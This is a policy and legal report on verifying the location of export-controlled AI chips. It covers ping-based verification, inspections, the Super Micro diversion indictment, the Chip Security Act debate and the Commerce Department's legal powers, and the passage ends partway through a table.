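# Legal hurdles to verifying the location of export-controlled AI chips, in the United States and abroad

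## What location checks on exported AI chips do and what they record

Location verification is any method of confirming where a computer chip is after its export. The term is mostly used for the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced of these chips to China and some other countries since 2022, but smugglers have kept moving them there. Members of Congress and researchers have therefore proposed checking, after the sale, that the chips stay where the US government allowed them to go. Whether such a check is legal, in the United States or in the country where the chip ends up, depends on what the check involves, who performs it and what data it records.

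A controlled chip is an advanced AI chip, or a product containing one, that needs US authorization for some exports. Examples include Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 processors and the servers built around them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Advanced AI chips fall mainly under two entries on the BIS control list, 3A090 and 4A090. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make Commerce require security mechanisms on exported chips, covers the same two entries, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

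Beyond the first sale, the rules also cover reexport, which is moving a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer, which is changing its end user or end use within one country. Diversion means moving the item to a place or user that its authorization does not allow.

### From the chip designer to the data center

A chip designer often has no dealings with the firm that ends up using its chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' components and supply finished systems to data centers and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from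 server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy through a reseller, which buys from one of a few large distributors. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world.

Under the EAR, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. A seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller is also liable for its own conduct, but tracing the chips it sold requires access to company records abroad and often the help of a foreign government.

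The license applications and export filings that BIS holds show how many chips went to which stated user, but not which chips a data center holds today. The general recordkeeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log, although foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance under its Data Center Validated End User program must keep such logs and report twice a year. Otherwise, the bureau depends on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures of violations and visits abroad, as Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Foreign plants also make most of the chips that US companies design for sale abroad, so US officers have fewer chances to notice or stop a shipment. Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location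 Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export. As one remedy, CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, proposed a duty to notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership.

Nobody knows how many chips are diverted. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but such models extrapolate from the schemes that investigators happened to detect. Over those two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Two countries' trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, it is no longer disputed that some diversion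 takes place. Huang told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

### The Super Micro case

The most detailed public account of a diversion is an indictment that a federal court in New York unsealed on March 19, 2026. It charges three people connected with the server builder Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to the manufacturer's facilities in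 Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors valued the diversion itself only for late April to mid-May 2025, at a minimum of about $510 million.

The manufacturer's compliance staff held up shipments and ordered audits to check where its goods were. The defendants allegedly responded by filling rented warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. The company's auditors inspected one of these warehouses in August 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the customer had enough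 data-center space for the servers it bought.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department conducted an end-use check, a visit by US officials to confirm that goods are with the stated user and put to the stated use. Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to loosen and reattach the serial-number stickers. The indictment alleges that Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer.

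Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The account remains an allegation against Liaw and Chang. Super Micro is not a defendant.

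### Documents, visits and cameras

The oldest way to check on a chip is to audit its paperwork. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each through contracts, invoices, bills of lading, shipping manifests and the receiving facility's intake records. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies. They think it is best used to confirm that US firms and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

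Before an on-site inspection, the data center sends in the export license, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of its racks, and the names and credentials of the staff who will receive the inspectors. The inspectors then check the serial numbers on a sample of machines against the inventory, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and write a report. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep the results in a central database. They rate such visits as highly effective but costly and invasive. Based on the Super Micro indictment, they say inspectors should verify who is showing them around and test whether the equipment runs.

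Video can replace an on-site visit. Either fixed cameras in the data center stream to the inspector, or an employee carries a camera through the building while the inspector asks to see a certain rack or a code held up to the lens. Both cost less than sending inspectors. Under another proposal, BIS would name particular chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, so no one would need to see the data center.

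GPS is poorly suited to continuously tracking chips in data centers because receivers need an unobstructed signal from satellites, and server halls are indoors.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based verification works from the speed of light instead. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a short message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that belongs to it alone, and the server checks the signature and notes how much time has passed. The signature establishes which chip answered. The time sets a limit on how far away that chip can be:

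maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent. The signal had to travel both ways, so it had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, the figure that *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* also uses, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. The most cautious assumption is that the signal moves at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. Cable detours, network queues and the chip's own processing all add time, so the chip is usually much closer than the calculated limit.

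If the landmark server is in Singapore, that single measurement rules out Hainan, China's southernmost province, and the entire Chinese mainland, which is what an export officer cares about. Hainan's southern tip is more than 1,900 km away, outside even the wider circle. But the measurement cannot distinguish a data center in Singapore from one in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km covers some 3.1 million square kilometers, nearly the area of India.

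A slow reply proves much less. In a round trip of 30 milliseconds, a signal could reach a chip 3,000 km away through fiber, a range that includes Guangzhou, but a chip across the street on a congested line could produce the same delay. Landmark servers therefore have to be fairly close to the chips. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* pessimistically assumes that signals on real networks take 0.03 milliseconds per kilometer each way. At that speed, a chip would have to be within 100 km of the server to reply within 6 milliseconds.

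Using several servers in different places narrows the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that set out the method for this purpose, puts the achievable precision between about 10 km and about 1,000 km. CSET's more recent figure is 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), a Voltgrid News article on Nvidia's own location software. If that figure is a radius, it describes an area more than four times the size of Singapore.

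An IAPS paper separates two tasks that are often both called "tracking." Showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country takes only a few well-placed servers, and IAPS thought this capability was worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Finding a chip that could be anywhere is much harder, and the paper left several of the problems involved unsolved.

The method also cannot locate a chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse, because the chip has no power or network connection and cannot reply. Diversion often happens at that stage. The Super Micro replicas could not have signed a reply either. The missing replies would have given an investigator a reason to ask questions, but would not by themselves have revealed where the real servers were. A determined smuggler can evade any kind of remote check.

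### What the checks cost and what they achieve

Early cost estimates were low. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The total is still small compared with the profits of the large chip companies.

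The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspection and ping-based verification meet all four criteria. Inventory software, mail-in requests, video and other forms of geolocation fail on security, and some also fail on other criteria. Avellar and Grunewald rate two of these methods more favorably, judging video moderately effective and mail-in requests highly effective. Both studies conclude that pings should be used for routine checks and that inspectors should follow up.

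The CSET team compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The simulations do not show that either method is worth its price. CSET concludes that location verification would come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET also sees "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added expense might deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

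A ping result gives BIS a reason to send an inspector or open a case, but someone still has to establish what happened to the chip.

### What a location record holds

A location record is the data a check leaves behind, and its contents vary considerably by method. The table's middle column follows the procedures that Avellar and Grunewald describe, except for the registry, where it follows IAPS. The ping row includes a network address because a chip needs one to exchange messages over the internet. Whom the data could identify is inferred.

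| Check | Likely contents of the record | Whom it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Licenses, contracts, invoices, shipping and warehouse records | Buyers, sellers and carriers; employees who signed the papers |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers, rack map, inventory, photographs, names and credentials of staff | The data center; the named staff; anyone in the photographs |
| Video inspection | The same, plus footage with time and place, and images of system dashboards | The data center; employees whose faces or voices the camera picks up |
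| Ping | Chip identifier, time, landmark server, length of the round trip, network address, estimated region | The operator of the machine, usually a company |
| Chip registry | Serial number, purchaser, country or place of installation | The purchaser, who may occasionally be an individual |

The ping record contains the least information of these, with nothing about the programs running on the chip or the people using them. IAPS stresses that the method would let owners make verifiable claims about where their chips are, without "invasive, unilateral monitoring". But the record can usually be combined with other information to identify a site or an owner. An estimated region 60 km across may contain a single large data center, and matching the chip identifier with a registry reveals the owner's name. If the owner is a consultant with one server in a back office, the network address may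 reveal that person's location.

Repeated pings also reveal more about a business, such as when it switched on new machines and when it moved them. IAPS suggests that regulators could use location data to spot large clusters of chips and roughly estimate the size of the AI model being trained there, which competitors would also like to know.

The chip designer, the exporter, an independent auditor or BIS could hold the data. The designer controls the chips' software, and Nvidia runs the servers for its own system. Exporters keep the sales documents, and under Avellar and Grunewald's plan they or the end users would start a ping whenever BIS asked for one. BIS has no scheme yet for accrediting independent auditors. CSET would have a certified third party run the ping servers. BIS could instead collect all the data itself, in the inspection database or in a central chip registry.

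Two checks on the same rack of servers can therefore raise quite different legal questions. If the rack is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, an inspection file would contain the names and photographs of Malaysian technicians, and a US official might have had to enter the country to compile it. The ping record might consist of a serial number, a network address, a time and a circle on a map, held by a company in California that pinged the chip with its owner's permission or on BIS's orders.

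## Who says the law allows location checks and who says it gets in the way

In the United States, most of the public argument over location checks concerns the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025. Little of it is about law. Supporters say the checks would not harm privacy and would help exports, and they assume the government can legally require them. Trade associations warn that foreign governments and customers will react badly, but they seldom name a law that a check would break. A smaller group of commentators accepts the aim and asks who would run the checks, who would guard the data, and what would happen to a company that ignored the requirement. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the location records of exported chips, so everyone is relying on a reading of legal texts or on a prediction.

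### The supporters' case

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the bill in the House. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, lists three more House members from each party as cosponsors.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes their case most fully in *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point reply to critics. The group argues that under the bill, companies rather than officials would check the chips. The companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, with "no real-time data feed to agencies". Ping-based verification would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles.

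The Action Fund adds that the industry already collects more revealing data. Data centers record the power use and temperature of each processor, and power patterns can show when a company is training an AI model. Nvidia promotes such monitoring to its customers. The group argues that if this monitoring is acceptable for profit, locating a chip within a 50-mile circle is acceptable for national security. The comparison is fair about how much the data reveals, but data centers choose to monitor their own machines or sign up for their supplier's monitoring. Privacy and data laws often depend on who collects the data, for what purpose and with whose consent, and a government mandate can change all three.

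In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) stresses that companies could choose their own method, including physical checks. They would have to detect and report possible diversions, but not hand over proprietary information or customers' data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) likewise calls the reporting duty "basic", but describes it more broadly. It says a company would notify Commerce whenever an exported chip changed location or turned up somewhere other than the place on the license application. The government would then have a record of even a routine move between two permitted data centers.

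The bill's own trigger is narrower, requiring "credible information" that a chip is in an unauthorized place or that someone has tampered with it. As introduced, the House bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce verify a chip's location and ownership directly, and keep a record of every controlled chip with its location and current user. So when supporters say the data stays with companies, they are describing how they expect the system to work, not something the text guaranteed.

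Supporters also expect the checks to increase exports. Senator Tom Cotton made this argument from the start, according to his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025). According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, BIS must now choose between restricting sales to whole regions where smuggling is likely, which drives buyers there toward Chinese chips, and approving the sales knowing that some chips will leak. If BIS could check where the chips were, it could approve more sales at less risk. But the checks would increase exports only if BIS chose to relax its licensing in return.

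Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill in June 2026, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* reports that they told congressional leaders in a letter that the bill would close gaps in the export controls and make US chipmakers more competitive. The companies, which would presumably gain business from a mandate, also wrote that stronger verification would give manufacturers and customers more confidence that they were following the rules.

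GeoComply, another company that sells location technology, offers the closest thing to a legal precedent in the supporters' material. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* (2026), written with the nonprofit American Security Fund, points to the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US financial sanctions. OFAC expects online financial firms to know where their users are, so that they do not serve people in sanctioned countries, and it recommends using "geolocation data" to do this. US authorities have fined firms that served people in those countries. GeoComply argues that if location technology can support sanctions, it can support export controls.

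The analogy shows that a US agency can expect private companies to use location data to comply with national security rules, but little more. An online bank checks location while dealing with its customer, and it receives the customer's network address as part of the service. By contrast, a chip exporter may have sold the hardware to a distributor years earlier and may have no contract with the data center now running it. OFAC's recommendation is also guidance on how to comply with a prohibition, and it does not require anyone to build a tracking function into a product.

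Cotton and Huizenga have implied that Commerce does not need to wait for Congress. In a letter of March 20, 2026, the day after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, they asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to begin carrying out parts of the bill, "including requiring technical anti-diversion solutions for advanced chips". They did not say in the letter which existing power the department would use (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026).

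### The Clipper Chip comparison

Some critics see the bill as a repeat of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. It was meant to protect calls and data from everyone except the government, which would have access to the keys. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the part of the design that gave the government access, that only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and that political support collapsed.

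The Center fears that location mechanisms could have a similar weakness. Manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism might be able to locate or even disable chips in military and government systems.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also cites the Clipper Chip, but it opposes remote shutdown and secret access and does not discuss location checks as such. Nvidia rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" feature, writing that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

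The Action Fund rejects the comparison between location checks and the Clipper Chip for three reasons. First, a software update could add ping-based verification to existing chips, so it wouldn't require new cryptographic hardware as the Clipper Chip did. Second, a ping has no access to a chip's computations, while the Clipper Chip was meant to let the government read private communications. Third, companies would run the location checks openly and Congress would receive unclassified reports, unlike the Clipper Chip program, which was classified and used secret algorithms.

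The second reason is the best one, because a location record contains no messages, so a flaw in the system would not by itself expose any. The third is weaker. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's sentence about software features to show that its proposal is not a backdoor, but leaves out the first word, "optional". The omission matters because a data center could not decline a check that US law made a condition of export without risking its supply of chips.

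The Action Fund also says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the provision it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It does not forbid the mechanisms themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the Senate version directed the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. In May 2025, Congressman Foster planned to go further with a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

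The comparison to the Clipper Chip does not settle much legally in either direction. The chip failed because buyers and politicians turned against it, and no court struck it down.

### The trade associations' case

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, said that the group could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and that hurrying them into law could undermine trust in American chips abroad. The full statement, in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, contains engineering, cost and trade objections but no legal ones.

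TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, thinks a US rule requiring chips abroad to answer location checks could provoke a backlash, even if nobody looked at any user's data. Many countries have strict laws on where companies may store and process data and who may see it. Their governments could see the checks as giving Washington "ongoing technical visibility into systems operating inside their borders". They might respond by passing localization laws, which require data or equipment to stay under local control, or by restricting American hardware. Chinese suppliers could then present themselves as the safer choice.

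TechNet does not name a country that would do this or an existing law that a ping would violate. It is predicting future laws, so evidence that current laws permit the checks would not refute its argument. The prediction matters because a data center may run a chip for years, and a check that was lawful when the chip was sold could become unlawful while the chip is still in use. The exporter would still have a duty to Commerce.

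The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents hardware, software and cloud companies, objects to a government mandate for location checks but not to the checks themselves. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn accepts that companies may have "valid commercial reasons" to verify location, but says a mandate would "create the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American AI technology. He calls allies' current worries about the security and privacy of US products unfounded, but expects the bill to increase them. ITI (2025) had earlier told lawmakers that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". The Software and Information Industry Association, another opponent, has raised similar concerns about competitiveness.

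Flynn's distinction is useful in law as well as in marketing. The same ping could be a service that a customer bought from Nvidia or a condition that the US government imposed on the customer. The record would be identical in both cases, but a foreign regulator might well treat the two differently.

Flynn also objects that the version then before the House Foreign Affairs Committee raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", meaning checks on what a chip is doing. These would be much more intrusive than a location check, and supporters could no longer say that the system reveals only where the chips are.

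### Standards first, or a mandate first

The associations want technical work to come before legislation. In July 2025, SIA, TechNet and others asked the House committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to lead it. ITI preferred to start with a study of location verification, which it said the White House's AI Action Plan had proposed. TechNet also wanted the standards process to examine "international legal implications, including data sovereignty considerations". Data sovereignty is the idea that a country's own law should govern the data and computing systems on its territory.

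The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the associations demand proof that the technology works at global scale but oppose the deployment that would provide it. The criticism has some merit, but a delay would help somewhat with the legal questions. Engineers could agree on which data a ping records and where the landmark servers are located, which a lawyer in Malaysia or Germany needs to know before advising a client, though engineers could not decide whether Malaysian or German law permits the result.

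The two camps also disagree about data centers that keep their machines off the internet. TechNet says that continuous location checks rely on a network connection that secure sites often lack. The Action Fund replies that the bill would let such sites use on-site audits, or certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. This answers the technical objection but may create a harder legal problem, because a government is more likely to assert authority over foreign inspectors on its soil than over a remote ping.

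Foster gave the strongest evidence so far against the claim that the checks may be infeasible. In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, Foster said that when Nvidia representatives discussed the bill's technical requirements, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The account is Foster's recollection of private talks, and Foster leads the bill. But it fits other evidence. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", engineers have shown working prototypes on H100 chips, and Nvidia already offers customers its own location software.

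If Foster's account is right, SIA can't easily maintain that location checks are "potentially infeasible" for Nvidia, the company whose chips matter most. But the legal objection remains, because Nvidia's ability to ping a chip in Jakarta doesn't settle whether Commerce may order it to, or whether Indonesian law lets the data center's operator cooperate. A system that works well would even make TechNet's scenario more likely, since a foreign government has little reason to legislate against checks that fail. Foster also told the magazine of plans for stricter legislation in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a license to operate and would have to prove it had one before connecting. Those plans would probably add to foreign customers' fears that location checks are a first step.

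Companies do not all agree with their trade associations. By September 2026 the bill had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee and was in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill. ITI urged lawmakers to remove it and two other export-control bills, and Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, quit the association over the issue, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Commentators who accept the aim and fault the drafting

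The House bill, as introduced, required exporters to equip their chips for location checks and report credible signs of diversion, but it set no penalties of its own. Commerce would presumably have relied on ECRA, which makes willful violations a crime. A willfulness test works better against smugglers who forge labels than against careless manufacturers. It may even encourage companies to do no more than the required minimum, because a company that knows little about its customers is hard to convict of acting willfully.

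The bill's central duty was also vague. It required exporters to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date it became law, but defined neither word. A company could argue that a yearly inventory was enough, while Commerce might expect a ping every day. Congress could avoid the dispute by making ping-based verification the default and requiring written reasons for anything else. It took a similar approach in 2020, when it had the federal standards agency set minimum security requirements for internet-connected devices that government agencies use and allowed listed exceptions.

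Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, calls the bill's intent "understandable" but expects law-abiding companies to bear most of the burden, including "navigating regulatory ambiguity, and reporting false positives". The reporting duty could lead to false positives because a slow reply can come from a diverted chip or from a congested line. Dorsey would treat a chip as suspicious if the area it could be in is too large, and would have the company alert the authorities. That reading of "credible information" is not plainly wrong, but it could produce a steady flow of reports on innocent customers when a network is busy. A stricter reading, also not plainly wrong, would let the company wait for more evidence, possibly for too long.

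Before the bill, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) raised other questions in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, which considered how governments might regulate AI through the chips it runs on. They asked who would act as "verifiers" and why anyone should trust them, how the verifiers would keep the information secure, and whether exposing it to a government would violate personal privacy or proprietary interests. Some of the mechanisms they considered would reveal much more than a ping, such as snapshots of an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They advised setting limits on what a mechanism may collect before deploying it.

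The Chip Security Act partly answers the first of these questions, since the exporter would do most of the checking. Its security provisions are thin. The instruction to "prioritize confidentiality" appears among the provisions on additional mechanisms that Commerce might require later, and does not clearly cover records from the first round of checks. A central list of where every advanced AI chip is installed would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Bernabei and her coauthors had imagined a similar national database, which would log chips' use, access and location, and doubted that companies would cooperate willingly.

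They based that doubt on the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple over unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple contested an order to help, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the case, so no court decided whether the government could compel Apple. The parallel is loose, because a location check does not unlock anyone's files, but a mandate would also force a manufacturer to use its technical control over a product it has already sold.

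### Where the views part on the law

In their letter, Cotton and Huizenga assume that Commerce can already order technical checks on exported chips. If it can, it matters less whether their bill passes over the opposition of the White House, which Semafor has reported. But a power to set conditions on new export licenses would not necessarily cover chips that left the country two years ago or that needed no license. The associations have concentrated on stopping the bill and have said little about what Commerce could do without it.

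Supporters rely heavily on the point that companies, not the government, would hold the data. This may matter less under the US Constitution than they suppose. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but a company that collects data under government orders may be acting on the government's behalf. And the chip's owner may be a foreign company with no constitutional rights to assert.

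The sides also make different assumptions about the location record. The Action Fund considers it rough information about a machine, less sensitive than a temperature log. TechNet expects foreign governments to object even though the record contains no user data. Both could be right, because a record that falls outside a country's privacy law could still come under a separate law on data from machines or important infrastructure.

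In their material, supporters barely mention the consent of the host state, the country where the chip is installed. Bernabei and her coauthors thought that an international system of checks would need the endorsement of foreign companies and governments, but the bill does not require either. An exporter could get the data center's agreement in the sales contract, but a contract between two companies cannot give a US official permission to inspect a server hall in Johor.

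## Whether the Commerce Department can order location checks

Even without a new statute, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can probably require location checks on the chips it licenses. Its power is weaker over chips that left the country before it required checks, resellers that never dealt with it, and exports that need no license. The Chip Security Act would close much of that gap for future shipments. As of December 9, 2026, it was part of the annual defense bill but not yet law. No court has ruled on BIS's existing powers to require these checks, so any answer depends on how the statute and regulations apply to the facts.

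### What the statute authorizes

Section 4813 of title 50 of the US Code lists powers that ECRA gives the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary may require licenses and attach conditions to them, require compliance measures, obtain necessary information from US and foreign persons, and monitor shipments. A catch-all at the end allows any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. The list does not mention tracking a product after delivery.

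BIS's lawyers would argue that a ping is a compliance measure and that its result is necessary information. A company opposing them would answer that the statute controls exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and that a chip installed in a rack in Johor is not undergoing any of these. BIS has the stronger argument, because an unauthorized reexport is hard to discover without finding out that the chip has moved. The company's case would be stronger if BIS also wanted to know what the chip was computing, since that information would do little to show whether anyone had moved it.

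In the defense act for fiscal year 1998, Congress required Commerce to verify, after shipment, every computer above a certain speed that went to a group of countries including China, India and Russia. Exporters had to report the shipments so that officials knew where to go. Opponents of a BIS rule could cite the act as evidence that Congress legislates when it wants checks on every machine, but the fact that Congress made the checks compulsory doesn't imply that Commerce couldn't have chosen to conduct them.

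### License conditions

License conditions are the firmest basis for a location check. Under part 750 of the EAR, a license covers only the transaction the applicant described, and the license holder must follow the license's conditions and inform the other parties of any that apply to them. BIS could therefore license 10,000 chips for a data center in Abu Dhabi on condition that the exporter ping each one weekly for three years and report any that stopped responding. An exporter that didn't send the pings would be violating the EAR, even if no chip had moved.

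BIS already attaches elaborate terms to chip licenses. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of some Nvidia chips to China case by case, provided that, among other things, an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips first. A weekly location check would be the same kind of requirement, though more of a continuing burden.

A condition is harder to add after a license has been issued. BIS may revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, which gives it strong leverage over chips that have not shipped. If the chips have already been delivered, BIS would have to argue that it can still change the terms of a completed sale, and nothing in part 750 clearly settles whether it can. BIS would do better to refuse new licenses to exporters that won't check their earlier shipments.

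BIS could also try to make software updates conditional on a location feature. ECRA covers software as well as goods, and data centers abroad need new drivers and firmware from the chip designer, so the condition would reach many chips already in service. This theory is untested, and data centers could respond by running old software for as long as practical.

### Exports that need no license

BIS cannot use license conditions to require location checks on sales that don't need a license. In May 2025, it announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing. The rules left in place required a license for China and the Gulf states, among others, but not for most sales to Singapore or Malaysia, where much of the suspected diversion passes through.

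One of the two ways BIS can create a license requirement is to send a company an "is informed" letter, which says that specified exports now need a license because of the risk of diversion or a forbidden use. Nvidia received one in August 2022 covering exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China, and another in April 2025 covering the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The letter takes effect immediately and needs no public rulemaking. It binds only the company that receives it, so a letter to Nvidia would not require a distributor in Kuala Lumpur to apply for a license unless BIS wrote to the distributor too.

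The other way is for BIS to issue a general rule requiring a license for controlled chips going to any country, with an exception for chips that respond to location checks. ECRA expressly allows exceptions, and BIS already has one that requires exporters of certain less powerful chips to notify it before shipping. An exporter could then choose between applying for a license and accepting the checks. This is probably the best available route to a broad mandate without Congress, though BIS would have to reimpose the worldwide licensing that the administration abandoned and deal with the same complaints from allies.

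### Records, inspections and subpoenas

BIS's other powers mostly let it collect information that already exists. Part 762 requires companies to keep contracts, invoices, correspondence and other papers about a transaction for five years, whether or not the export needed a license, and to produce them when BIS asks. It does not require anyone to check where a chip is today. But if a designer already runs a location service for its customers, as Nvidia does, the results may count as records of a transaction, particularly if they show a chip crossing a border. Even if they don't, section 4820 of title 50 lets the department demand "any other information" from people subject to the statute and issue subpoenas. So BIS may be able to get location records from a company that collects them voluntarily, although it has no general rule requiring companies to collect them.

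Section 758.7 of the EAR allows officials to inspect goods leaving the United States, examine the paperwork and stop the shipment. It does not cover chips already in a foreign data center, or a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Thailand without passing through a US port.

Foreign data centers approved under the Data Center Validated End User program may receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, they agree to keep inventory logs, report regularly, and undergo reviews by US officials. A location ping would demand much less and would be easy to add. BIS created the program by regulation in 2024, without a new statute. But the program is voluntary, and a company set up to send chips to China presumably won't apply.

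BIS can discourage everyone else from refusing. It can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which triggers license requirements for doing business with that company. The EAR's examples of conduct that can justify a listing include preventing an end-use check or refusing to provide information about the goods. BIS could argue that a data center that blocked pings had done this. But the wording predates any proposal to check chips remotely, and a court might read it as covering only visits and inquiries by officials.

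The table applies each power to the three hard cases.

| Power | Chip already sold | Later reseller | Export needing no license |
|---|---|---|---|
| License condition | Yes, if the original license contained it; doubtful if BIS adds it later | Only if the license or a later authorization covers the reseller | No |
| Letter requiring a license | Only if the chip moves again | Only if BIS notifies the reseller | Yes, because the export then needs a license |
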